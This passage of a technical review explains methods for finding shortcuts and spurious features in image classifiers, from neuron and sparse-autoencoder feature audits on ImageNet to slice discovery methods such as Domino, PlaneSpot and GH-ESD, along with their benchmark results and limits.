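layer activations ≈ a constant + (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

Most feature strengths are zero for any one input. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, so dog faces and cupcakes get separate directions even if they share neurons. The auditor switches off a feature by setting its strength to zero and passing the altered activations to the next layer.

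*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents manipulating features as a way to run controlled experiments on vision models. If a feature in a bird classifier seems to represent blue plumage, a researcher can suppress it and see whether the predicted species changes.

The labels can still be wrong. Researchers usually interpret a feature in a vision transformer by looking at the image patches where it is most active. But each layer mixes information from the whole image, so those patches may not be what caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace each activation back to the patches that drive it. One feature in CLIP needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, so they described it as a "roaring face". Inserting the patches they had traced controlled the features better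 than inserting the most active ones. An auditor who labels a feature from its most active patch could attribute an activation to the background when an animal caused it, or the reverse.

Removing one feature may also do very little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight selected features of an aircraft classifier on the 50 images that activated each one most. Suppressing a single feature never changed the predicted class, and the average drop in the correct class's score was at most 0.098. Blurring parts of the picture had a much larger effect, so the classifier evidently used what was in the picture, and an auditor who had tested only the features might have cleared it too soon.

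An intervention can also fail for technical reasons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes tests on models whose true features are known. Even a perfect match between a learned direction and a true feature, it argues, is only a correlation until someone intervenes. It scores an intervention by comparing the intended effect with the side effects:

specificity = drop in the target feature ÷ average change in all the other features

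A ratio near 1 means that removing the direction disturbed everything about equally. In the reverse test, which adds a feature instead of removing it, one direction matched the true feature but pointed the opposite way. Adding that direction had a measured effect of exactly zero, although subtracting it would have worked. An auditor could easily have taken that zero as proof that the feature did nothing.

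Two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points learn different dictionaries of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired the most similar features from two such autoencoders and removed each in turn. The two removals had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the layer and the dictionary size. An audit finding that rests on one autoencoder is therefore worth repeating with another before anyone acts on it.

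Researchers have also used these features to reduce a model's dependence on spurious attributes. *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, used labels of the spurious attribute to choose which features to suppress. This is evidence that suppression can remove a known shortcut, but an auditor looking for unknown shortcuts has no such labels.

### How many flagged neurons carry a real shortcut?

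Even a fairly accurate audit can produce mostly false alarms if real shortcuts are rare. Suppose a hypothetical layer has 1,000 neurons, and 20 of them carry real shortcuts. The audit flags 80% of those 20, which is 16 neurons, and 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Only 16 of the 114 flagged neurons, or 14%, carry real shortcuts.

Suppose the auditor also measures how much each flagged neuron affects the class score and drops those with little effect, and that this filter keeps 14 of the 16 real finds and 14 of the 98 false ones.

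| Stage | Real shortcuts | Other neurons | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by label | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Flagged and important | 14 | 14 | 50% |

The filter misses two real finds but saves the auditor from testing 86 neurons. Dreyer and colleagues include such a measure in their procedure, and Neuhaus and colleagues build it into the search using neural PCA.

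The filter works less well if the network spreads a shortcut over many neurons, because each neuron looks unimportant on its own. If the filter kept only 6 of the 16 real finds, the share of finds that are real would still rise to 30%, but the audit would have missed 14 of the 20 shortcuts. Testing neurons with related labels as a group would recover some of these.

The filter also cannot remove an important neuron with a wrong label. A neuron that responds to an ox's horns but is labeled "tree branches" would look suspicious and have a large effect on the "ox" score, so it would remain after both steps. The auditor needs pictures of branches without oxen to show that the neuron does not respond to branches.

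## How many real shortcuts have audits of internal features found in ImageNet?

Two research groups have searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts by examining a classifier's internal features. One counted 630 spurious features and the other 322. Tests on photographs that show the feature without the class object have since confirmed 100 of the 322, so 100 is the best-supported count available.

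In both searches, people looked at pictures of what a neuron, or a mixture of neurons, responds to and decided whether it belonged to the class. No program wrote neuron labels, so the results are evidence about what people can find by inspecting a network's internals, more than about how well automatic naming works.

### Five neurons for each class

The first search, *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), began with 232 classes. It used an adversarially robust ResNet50, a network trained on pictures with small alterations designed to fool it. This network classifies only 57.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 81.2% for a good ordinary ResNet50, but its neurons are much easier to visualise.

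The last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, far too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked them by how much they add to the class score on average:

importance for a class = average activation × weight for the class

The average covers the training images that the network assigned to the class. People inspected only the five highest-ranked neurons.

An earlier method picked the neurons most closely associated with the classifier's mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected it because it misses spurious features that cause no mistakes.

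For each neuron, paid online workers saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps marking the regions responsible. They also saw copies of the images, altered to raise the activation further. The copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

Five workers judged whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A neuron counted as spurious for a class if most of them chose a separate object or the background. In total, 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs met this criterion, spread over 93 classes.

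*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to the other 768 classes and found 468 more spurious pairs. It reports a total of 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, in 357 classes, although the earlier count and these 468 add up to 628. The extension took 19,200 judgements at 10 cents each, or $1,920. Workers earned about $8 an hour, so the work took them roughly 240 hours.

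Some of the verdicts were close. For the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, three workers decided that what one neuron responded to was the mountain behind the animal, and two decided that it was the animal. The total also contains near-duplicates. Neuhaus and colleagues found that four neurons for the class "groom" had almost the same images. The workers had judged three of them spurious and one a proper part of the class.

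The method's inventors acknowledge that it covers only five neurons per class and that heatmaps are a poor way to show features without a clear location, such as a person's gender or race.

### Do other classifiers use the same features?

The ranking guarantees that each of these neurons adds to the class score in the robust network. It doesn't show that ordinary classifiers use the same features, or that a feature alone is enough to trigger the class.

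Singla and Feizi tested ordinary classifiers by adding noise to the image regions that the neurons had marked. For the class "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious features lowered an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the duck's own features lowered it by less than 5%. But across four standard classifiers and all the classes, spurious regions and regions showing the object's own features mattered about equally.

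Wang and colleagues, including Singla and Feizi, later abandoned this test. Noisy pictures are unlike the images a classifier normally processes, the results depended on the type and amount of noise, and some newer classifiers are trained on noisy images.

They replaced it with a comparison of unaltered images. For each class, they ranked the validation images by how strongly each one activated the spurious neurons, then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images. All 89 classifiers they tried did worse on the images without the spurious feature, by 10 to 30 percentage points when averaged over the classes. The gaps for individual classes were similar across classifiers, with an average correlation of 0.69. This suggests that the classifiers learn to rely on spurious features from the training data they share.

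In 15.7% of the classes, classifiers were less accurate, rather than more accurate, on images that showed a lot of the spurious feature. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images that showed a lot of the car than on those that showed little of it. The car's body is a spurious feature for "car wheel", but it also defines ImageNet's car classes, and the classifiers often predicted one of those instead.

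Some of these "errors" are arguably correct answers. In the five classes with the largest reversed gaps, 80% of the images with the most spurious features contained objects from several ImageNet classes, compared with 8% of the images with the fewest. Like other performance gaps, these don't prove that a classifier relies on the features. Nobody has measured how many of the 630 features make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

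### Mixtures of neurons

The second search was for features that do that. Neuhaus and colleagues inspected mixtures of neurons, which they found with class-wise neural PCA (principal component analysis).

The method first multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight for the class. For one image, this gives 2,048 numbers that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The researchers compute these numbers for every training image of the class, then subtract each neuron's average to show how each image differs from a typical member of the class.

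Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these lists vary most. Each direction, or component, is a fixed mixture of neurons. All the components are at right angles to each other, so they tend to pick out different groups of images. The class score can now be written as a sum over components instead of neurons:

class score = constant + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + …

contribution of a component = (sum of its entries) × (position of the image along it)

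Suppose a picture differs from the average hummingbird image in just two neurons, which add 3 and 4 more to the score than usual. A component with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on these neurons points exactly in the direction of that difference, and the picture lies 5 units along it. The component contributes (0.6 + 0.8) × 5 = 7, the same total as the two neurons. A person can therefore inspect the whole effect in one component.

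### Why single neurons missed the bird feeder

A hummingbird feeder is fully visible in 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. The earlier search did not find the feeder, probably because averages hide features that appear in only some of a class's images.

Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the "hummingbird" score when an image shows a feeder and nothing otherwise. If 15% of the hummingbird images show a feeder, the neuron adds 0.6 on average, so a ranking by average contribution puts it below a neuron that adds 1 for every hummingbird image. Neural PCA ranks by variation instead, so it puts the feeder neuron first, because that neuron's contribution has a variance of about 2 (0.15 × 0.85 × 4²) and the other's has a variance of zero.

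The top neurons for a class also tend to be redundant. For "badger", the same five images activated three of the top five neurons most strongly, so the workers judged the same pictures three times.

To check that the difference came from the method, Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the robust network from the earlier search. The top five components for "hummingbird" covered more varied groups of images than the top five neurons, including the feeder. The top components for "groom" included the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees, all of which the researchers considered spurious.

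### From 337 components to 322

The team ran the main search on their own robust ResNet50. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and generated a picture for each component, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence.

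A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated picture, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of all six. The component counted as spurious only if the generated picture mainly showed something outside the class, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly outside the class object. The first condition is the most demanding. If a picture generated from grey shows a bird feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification.

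This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so this check could not recover any that the researcher had missed.

| | Top neurons | Neural PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Shown for each class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| Ranked by | Average contribution to the class score | Confidence in the generated picture |
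| Judges | 5 online workers, majority decides | 2 people, both must agree |
| Looking for | Any spurious feature | Harmful spurious features |
| Judged spurious | 630 of 5,000 | 322 of 10,000 |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The larger total doesn't mean that inspecting single neurons works better. The first study counted any feature outside the object, while the second also required signs that the feature alone could trigger the class. The studies also used different networks and inspected different numbers of candidates, and the 630 includes repeats of the same feature.

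Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 of the spurious features they had found for closer testing, each from a different class. In 46 of those classes, the earlier search, which inspected single neurons, had reported no spurious feature. This shows that the two searches are partly complementary, but it is not a fair estimate of how much inspecting single neurons misses, because all 100 classes were ones where the other method had found something.

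### Photographs of the feature without the object

The team looked for confirmation in OpenImages, which has about 9 million photographs. They sorted the photographs by a component's contribution and checked the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph only if the class object was absent and three ordinary classifiers also assigned it to the class.

For "freight car", this left 179 photographs, many of them of graffiti. ImageNet's freight cars are often covered in graffiti, and all four classifiers had learned to classify graffiti alone as a freight car. For "hummingbird", 77 remained, mostly of red flowers, because OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders. The team found more feeders on Flickr. Two of the pictures show bees on a feeder, and the classifiers labeled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

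ImageNet's test set has few images of graffiti without a freight car, so this shortcut causes few test errors. Other shortcuts do cause errors. For example, jets of water are common in images of both fireboats and fountains, but more common with fireboats, and the classifiers mistook many fountains for fireboats.

For a systematic test, the team built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of the 100 selected features, or 7,500 in total. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature and not the class object. The team also relaxed the other condition, requiring only two of the four classifiers to make the mistake.

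They scored classifiers by AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier gives the class a higher probability on a real test image of that class than on a photograph from the dataset. A classifier that ignored the spurious features should score close to 1.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 used in the search | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
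| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet only | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |

Training on the larger version helps partly because it has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as flags and bird feeders. But a classifier with a high AUC can still make many mistakes. The last classifier in the table had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" because it was less confident about photographs of handwriting without a quill than about real quills, but it still labelled more than 70% of those handwriting photographs as "quill".

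### What the dataset can't measure

Spurious ImageNet shows that the failures occur in real photographs, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because the team kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers misclassified it.

Choosing 75 photographs because each causes the mistake in at least two classifiers doesn't show how common the mistake is. Someone could choose such a set from 1,000 photographs of bird feeders whether 100 or 900 of them caused the mistake. The photographs are also extreme examples, because the team searched from the top of a list sorted by the component's contribution.

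For one small check in the paper, the team collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, of buildings and canals, and of American flags, without using any classifier to choose them. The robust network labelled 6 of the feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the canal scenes "gondola" and 7 of the flags "flagpole".

The mistakes occurred in 21 of 30 cases, so they are clearly not rare for these three features. But the sample is tiny, so a result of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. The team also found the features in the robust network, which has the lowest AUC in the comparison, so stronger classifiers probably make the mistakes less often.

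The team used the same 30 pictures for an ablation test. They recalculated the class score with the spurious component's contribution set to zero whenever it was positive, a correction they call SpuFix. The mistakes fell from 21 to 7. This is good evidence that much of the network's reliance on these features comes through these components, which the heatmaps and selected photographs could not establish.

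Across the whole dataset, the correction raised the robust network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. For other classifiers, the team had to find the closest matching direction in each one's last hidden layer, and the gains were much smaller. The AUC of the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet rose from 0.803 to 0.819. These classifiers make the same mistakes as the robust network, but the directions carried over from it account for only a small part of those mistakes.

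No one has tested the other 222 components on the list with real photographs on this scale. Many are probably genuine shortcuts, because the marking was strict, but for most of them the evidence is two people's judgement and a generated picture.

### Editing a feature into a picture

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used generated images to check some of the neural PCA search's findings. All three had also worked on that search, so the check was not independent, although it used a new kind of test.

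The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise and a text prompt into a realistic picture. They directly adjusted the noise and the numerical form of the prompt until the picture raised or lowered the activation of a chosen neuron. A penalty for changing the main object kept the edits mostly in the background.

One of the neurons that workers had judged spurious belonged to the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing the activation of a "prairie chicken" neuron had the same effect on dry grass. In both cases, the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly while the animal stayed almost the same. The altered images from the original search had activated the neurons more strongly, but those images looked artificial and mostly lowered the classifier's confidence.

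The team then tested components from the neural PCA search on pictures of other classes. In pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, they increased a component for "great white shark". The water's surface changed and the classifier switched to "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing resembling a shark had appeared.

The higher class score is expected, because the component's contribution is part of the score. The visible change was in the water, which is more informative because the program would probably have drawn fins or teeth if the component had represented sharks.

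Augustin and colleagues also measured where the neurons respond. For four neurons that workers had judged spurious, 77% to 86% of the heatmap lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for four judged part of the class. The difference supports the workers' judgments, though the penalty on changing the object raises all of these figures.

The check covers only a handful of classes, too few to estimate what share of the 630 or the 322 are false alarms. Like LINE, it is limited to what its image generator can produce.

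### A search without annotators

In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng claimed in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* to discover spurious correlations automatically, without human annotation. They studied vision transformers with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network similar to a sparse autoencoder except that it imitates the transformer's calculations across several layers. Fixed weights link the transcoder's features, and the team calls the resulting network of features a concept circuit.

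The strength of a link depends on how well the output of one feature matches the input of a later one. This can be large for features that are almost never active together, in which case the link has little practical effect. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply it by the share of images on which both are active:

adjusted link = raw link × share of images on which both features are active

The adjustment was tested on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the ten most important features for each class with their average values. Choosing the features by the adjusted links reduced a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while choosing them by the raw links reduced it only to 48%.

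To find spurious features, a program first picks the feature with the most influence on a class. It then looks for earlier features that are strongly linked to it but rarely activate with it on images of the class. The images come from ImageNet and two other datasets, to reduce the influence of any one dataset.

The team presents two shortcuts, graffiti for "freight car" and the bird feeder for "hummingbird". Both were already on the list from the neural PCA search, and the team offers no check on them beyond that match. The method therefore has no verified new shortcuts. The team also acknowledges that someone must still inspect the features to interpret them.

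A separate experiment shows that the features can encode a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear over water, a CLIP-based classifier recognised 48% of the water birds pictured on land. Switching off features linked to the background raised this to 71%, while accuracy for land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. But the team chose those features using training images already sorted by background, so they were removing a known shortcut.

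The discovery rule probably has two weaknesses. It looks for strong links between features that are rarely active together, and these are the links most likely to be artefacts, as the team itself assumes in its adjustment. It could also miss the most extreme shortcuts. Neuhaus and colleagues found that classifiers recognise the class "puck" entirely from ice-hockey players and the rink, because the puck is tiny or not visible. Since the players and the rink appear in nearly every image of the class, the rule would probably count them as genuine signs of a puck.

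## How does slice discovery work, and how many planted failures does it recover?

Domino, the slice discovery system that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs only the pictures, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions, not the network's activations. An auditor can therefore use it on a classifier that a company offers only as an online service. Domino recovered 36% of the 1,235 planted failures in one benchmark. Newer methods have outperformed it, though mostly on other tests. Many of the failures that researchers plant are not shortcuts.

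Slice discovery should use pictures from outside the training set. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that classifiers usually fit their training pictures almost perfectly. Those pictures therefore provide few mistakes to group.

### How Domino groups and names mistakes

Domino first turns each image into an embedding. For everyday photographs it uses CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. CLIP is poorly suited to X-rays, so the team trained replacement models on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. An auditor in another specialist field would need similar pairs of images and text.

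The second step is clustering. Ordinary clustering would group pictures by content, whether or not the classifier got them right. Adding the size of the classifier's error to each embedding as one more number often fails, probably because the hundreds of other numbers drown it out. Domino instead fits a mixture model, which assumes that every picture comes from one of several slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. The program adjusts the slices to make this quantity as large as possible:

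log-likelihood = sum over pictures of log [ sum over slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(true label | slice)^γ × P(predicted label | slice)^γ ]

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. At 0, only the pictures' content matters. A high value separates mistakes from correct predictions more strictly, but the pictures in a slice may have less in common.

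Suppose the classifier missed a collapsed lung in a picture that could belong to slice A or slice B. The slices are equally large and contain only collapsed lungs. The picture's embedding fits B five times better, but the classifier predicted "healthy" for 90% of the pictures in A and only 5% of those in B, so the prediction fits A 18 times better. With γ at 0, the prediction is ignored and the picture goes to B. With γ at 1, the picture goes to A, which is 3.6 times as likely as B (18 divided by 5). The team set γ to 10, which raises the 18 to the tenth power and makes the prediction almost impossible to outweigh in this example. In practice the embeddings have up to 256 dimensions, and one slice can easily fit a picture billions of times better than another, so the embedding still affects which slice the picture is assigned to.

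Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which the predicted labels differ most from the true ones.

Domino's last step is to name each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of cars in snow, this removes most of the information about cars and leaves mostly the snow. Domino then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. A slice defined by something missing, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, is probably harder to name this way, because few phrases describe an absence.

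### Three kinds of planted failure

To test Domino, the team trained a separate classifier for each of 1,235 settings and used the training data to plant a weakness in it. They kept a setting only if accuracy was at least 10 points lower inside the planted slice than outside it.

| Kind | What the team did to the data | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Made one subclass only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |
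| Correlated | Made the label correlate with another attribute, at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Mislabelled | Gave wrong labels to 1% to 30% of one subclass | 327 |

Thirty of the settings use recordings of brain activity instead of pictures.

Of the three kinds of planted weakness, only the correlated kind can be a shortcut, because the other two come from too few examples or wrong labels and do not require the classifier to depend on a wrong cue. In a correlated setting, the planted slice consists of the pictures where the label and the attribute disagree. The team did not edit the attribute to check whether the classifiers relied on it.

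The score is precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical pictures in a returned slice that belong to the planted slice. If Domino returns several slices, the benchmark uses the one that matches best. This is generous, because an auditor would not know which slice to look at. The benchmark also doesn't penalize the other slices, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of all 1,235 settings, and no earlier method recovered more than 23%. A slice counts as recovered if precision exceeds a threshold, but the paper doesn't state which threshold was used for the 36% figure.

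The paper also reports that Domino generated the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. The team scored names only for everyday photographs, so this is not a share of all 1,235 settings. It is also not a share of the slices Domino recovered. The correct name or a synonym ranked first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlated ones and 39.0% of mislabelled ones. Weighted by the number of settings, the average would be about 39%, so the reported 35% matches only the result for rare slices. The correct name was among the first ten for 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% respectively.

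Domino may have missed some planted slices because the trained classifiers had other weaknesses and it found those instead. The team therefore simulated classifiers that were right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% elsewhere, with the remaining errors spread at random. Even then, Domino's average precision on photographs was only 0.57.

### Why a simple list of mistakes can beat clustering

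For correlated slices, a much simpler method that sorts pictures by true and predicted label, without clustering, did better than Domino. If a classifier relied completely on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, the collapsed lungs it missed would be exactly those without a drain, so a list of the missed cases would already be the planted slice. The simple method doesn't help identify what those pictures have in common, however. Domino's clustering was far more useful for rare and mislabelled slices, where its average precision on photographs was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method.

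Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried replacing CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's own activations. This lowered precision on photographs by almost 15 points overall, but by much less on correlated slices. They expected the smaller loss because a classifier that relies on a cue will probably represent it. Access to the network's internals therefore matters most for the kind of failure that neuron-label audits are meant to find.

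### PlaneSpot and SpotCheck

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced PlaneSpot, which Johnson and colleagues later compared with Domino in a user study. PlaneSpot works on one class at a time and does use the classifier's own activations. It compresses the last hidden layer into two numbers per picture, so that similar pictures lie close together on a flat map. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third number and clusters the pictures. The clusters come back in order of this product:

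importance = error rate × number of errors

A cluster with 20 errors in 50 pictures scores 8, and one with 8 errors in 10 pictures scores 6.4, so the larger cluster ranks first even though its error rate is lower.

The team also built SpotCheck, a benchmark in which classifiers decide whether an artificial picture of simple shapes contains a square. To plant a failure, the team gave wrong labels to every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a blue circle on a grey background. The classifiers were right on about 99% of the other pictures and almost none of the affected ones. Because the team controlled every feature, they knew all the failures and could count false alarms.

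A reported group counts as correct if at least 80% of its pictures belong to one planted failure. A method recovers a failure if its correct groups together contain at least 80% of that failure's pictures. This standard is stricter than precision-at-10, which a method can pass by finding ten pictures out of hundreds.

Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 classifiers, each with one to three planted failures. One method, Spotlight, searches the embedding space for regions where the classifier does badly, and another, Barlow, fits a decision tree to the features of an adversarially robust network. The team also planted failures in classifiers of real photographs from COCO, a large public collection. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for this test because the task was harder.

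| Method | Failures recovered, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Failures recovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false discovery rates make the methods look better than they are. The team left out classifiers for which a method recovered nothing, and counted only the top-ranked groups the method needed to reach its recovery score. They could not calculate the rate for photographs, because the photograph classifiers may have had weaknesses that nobody planted.

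The methods recovered a smaller share of the failures when a classifier had more of them, and they often merged two failures into one group. They may therefore do worse on real classifiers, which can have many more than three failures. All the methods except Spotlight also did worse on failures with narrower definitions. On photographs, all four had more trouble with "elephants with people" than with a whole category such as "zebras".

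SpotCheck provides little evidence about shortcuts because the team used wrong labels to plant every failure, including those in the photographs. In Domino's terms, these failures are all mislabelled slices. The 88% result shows that PlaneSpot can find a region where a classifier is nearly always wrong, which is easier than finding a shortcut that causes occasional mistakes.

### The same methods on Domino's benchmark

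Yu and colleagues ran three of these methods and their own, MCSD, on the public version of Domino's benchmark. The table gives average precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot led on SpotCheck and comes last here, so a method's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another.

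MCSD links each picture to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. It then looks for a set of pictures with large errors and many links among themselves:

value of a slice = total error of its pictures + λ × number of links between them

The set may not exceed a fixed share of the pictures, and λ sets the weight given to coherence. MCSD beat Domino on every kind of failure, but in the correlated settings, fewer than half of the pictures MCSD ranked highest belonged to the planted slice. Domino's results were also worst in these settings, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues had generally found rare slices hardest.

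All of these methods group pictures partly by what they look like. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) argue that the mistakes in a slice should instead have the same cause. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the error on each test picture would change if a given training picture had been missing, then groups test pictures whose errors depend on the training data in similar ways. They report that InfEmbed beat earlier methods on both Domino's benchmark and SpotCheck. It needs the classifier's internal parameters and training data, so it cannot replace Domino when an auditor has only predictions.

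### From clusters to hypotheses in words

Many newer methods use language earlier. Bias-to-Text captions misclassified images and looks for keywords that fit them better than they fit correctly classified ones. According to a summary in *CASPER* (2026), LADDER compares the average embedding of the correct predictions in a class with that of the mistakes, then retrieves sentences that describe the difference. FACTS still relies on clusters, but it first exaggerates the classifier's biases so that the failing groups stand out.

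HiBug and its successor, *HiBug2* (2025), tag every picture and search for combinations of tags with low accuracy. Each slice therefore has a description from the start, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) extends the use of text to medicine, using reports and patient data as well as images.

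*GH-ESD*, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed at Apple, starts with hypotheses and tests them. The team designed it mainly for object detection, where a program must locate and name each object in a picture, but also tested it on image classifiers.

The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model suggests likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", from a short description of the task. A vision-language model also describes a sample of images from the dataset, and the language model turns recurring details in these descriptions into further hypotheses.

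The vision-language model then has to say whether each object or picture fits each hypothesis. The program doesn't simply take the answer. It uses the model's internal scores for the words "yes" and "no":

match = e^(score for "yes") ÷ (e^(score for "yes") + e^(score for "no"))

If bicycles at night are a problem, errors should become more common as the match gets stronger. The program keeps the cases with a match above 0.5, sorts them and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors. A hypothesis passes if any of these lines has a slope above 0.2.

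This test is easy to pass by chance. Suppose a window contains five pictures with match scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the classifier gets only the best-matching one wrong. The slope is then 1.6, eight times the threshold. With many windows and hypotheses, some will pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance. This version is safer for an auditor because it did as well on their benchmark (an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77, where F1 combines precision and recall) and remained stable when they corrected for testing many hypotheses.

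Testing hypotheses has one advantage over clustering. The language model suggests them from the task description without seeing the classifier's mistakes, so the mistakes can serve as independent evidence.

### How many of the hypotheses are right?

Zhang and colleagues collected the mistakes of several detection programs on about 12,000 pictures. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours on these and a similar set for another task. The team then replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the correct answer, so any report of a different failure was a false alarm.

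| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices reported | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of reported slices that match a real failure | 74% | 36% |
| Share of real failures found | 90% | 71% |

GH-ESD therefore raised about 27 false alarms and HiBug2 about 2,300. At five seconds per description, reading GH-ESD's list would take less than ten minutes and reading HiBug2's about five hours. But the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged whether each slice matched a failure, so it may have favoured descriptions in its own style.

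Hypotheses suggested from the task description alone reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with only 0.21 for those from the dataset and 0.73 for both together. The low dataset score is worrying because shortcuts often depend on accidental patterns in a particular dataset. One could guess from general knowledge that bicycles are hard to see at night, but probably not that a classifier will mistake graffiti for a freight car.

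### Recent results on shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues also compared methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++, three image datasets with known correlations. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, hair colour correlates with gender. In NICO++, the team made objects correlate with their surroundings at three strengths. The table gives precision-at-10.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ at 75% | NICO++ at 95% |
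|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – |

NICO++ still separates the best methods, but Waterbirds no longer does. On NICO++, GH-ESD's precision is more than twice Domino's. A version of FACTS that also uses visual explanations comes close to GH-ESD and narrowly beats it at the middle strength, 90%. Domino's 36% is therefore an outdated measure of what slice discovery can do, but no single figure has replaced it. HiBug2 argued in 2025 that methods work too differently to be compared fairly and called for a standard benchmark.

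The same method can get very different scores on a dataset of the same name. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Domino scored only 0.53 on Waterbirds with an ordinary classifier, and 0.61 on CelebA. The CelebA tasks were different, since the classifier in *CB-SLICE* predicted sex instead of hair colour. The choice of pictures may explain much of the gap on Waterbirds. The official validation set lacks the correlation between bird and background, so it contains plenty of water birds on land. Konforti and colleagues took their validation pictures from the training set, where such birds are rare. Auditors usually have pictures from the same source as the training data, so they should expect something closer to the lower score.

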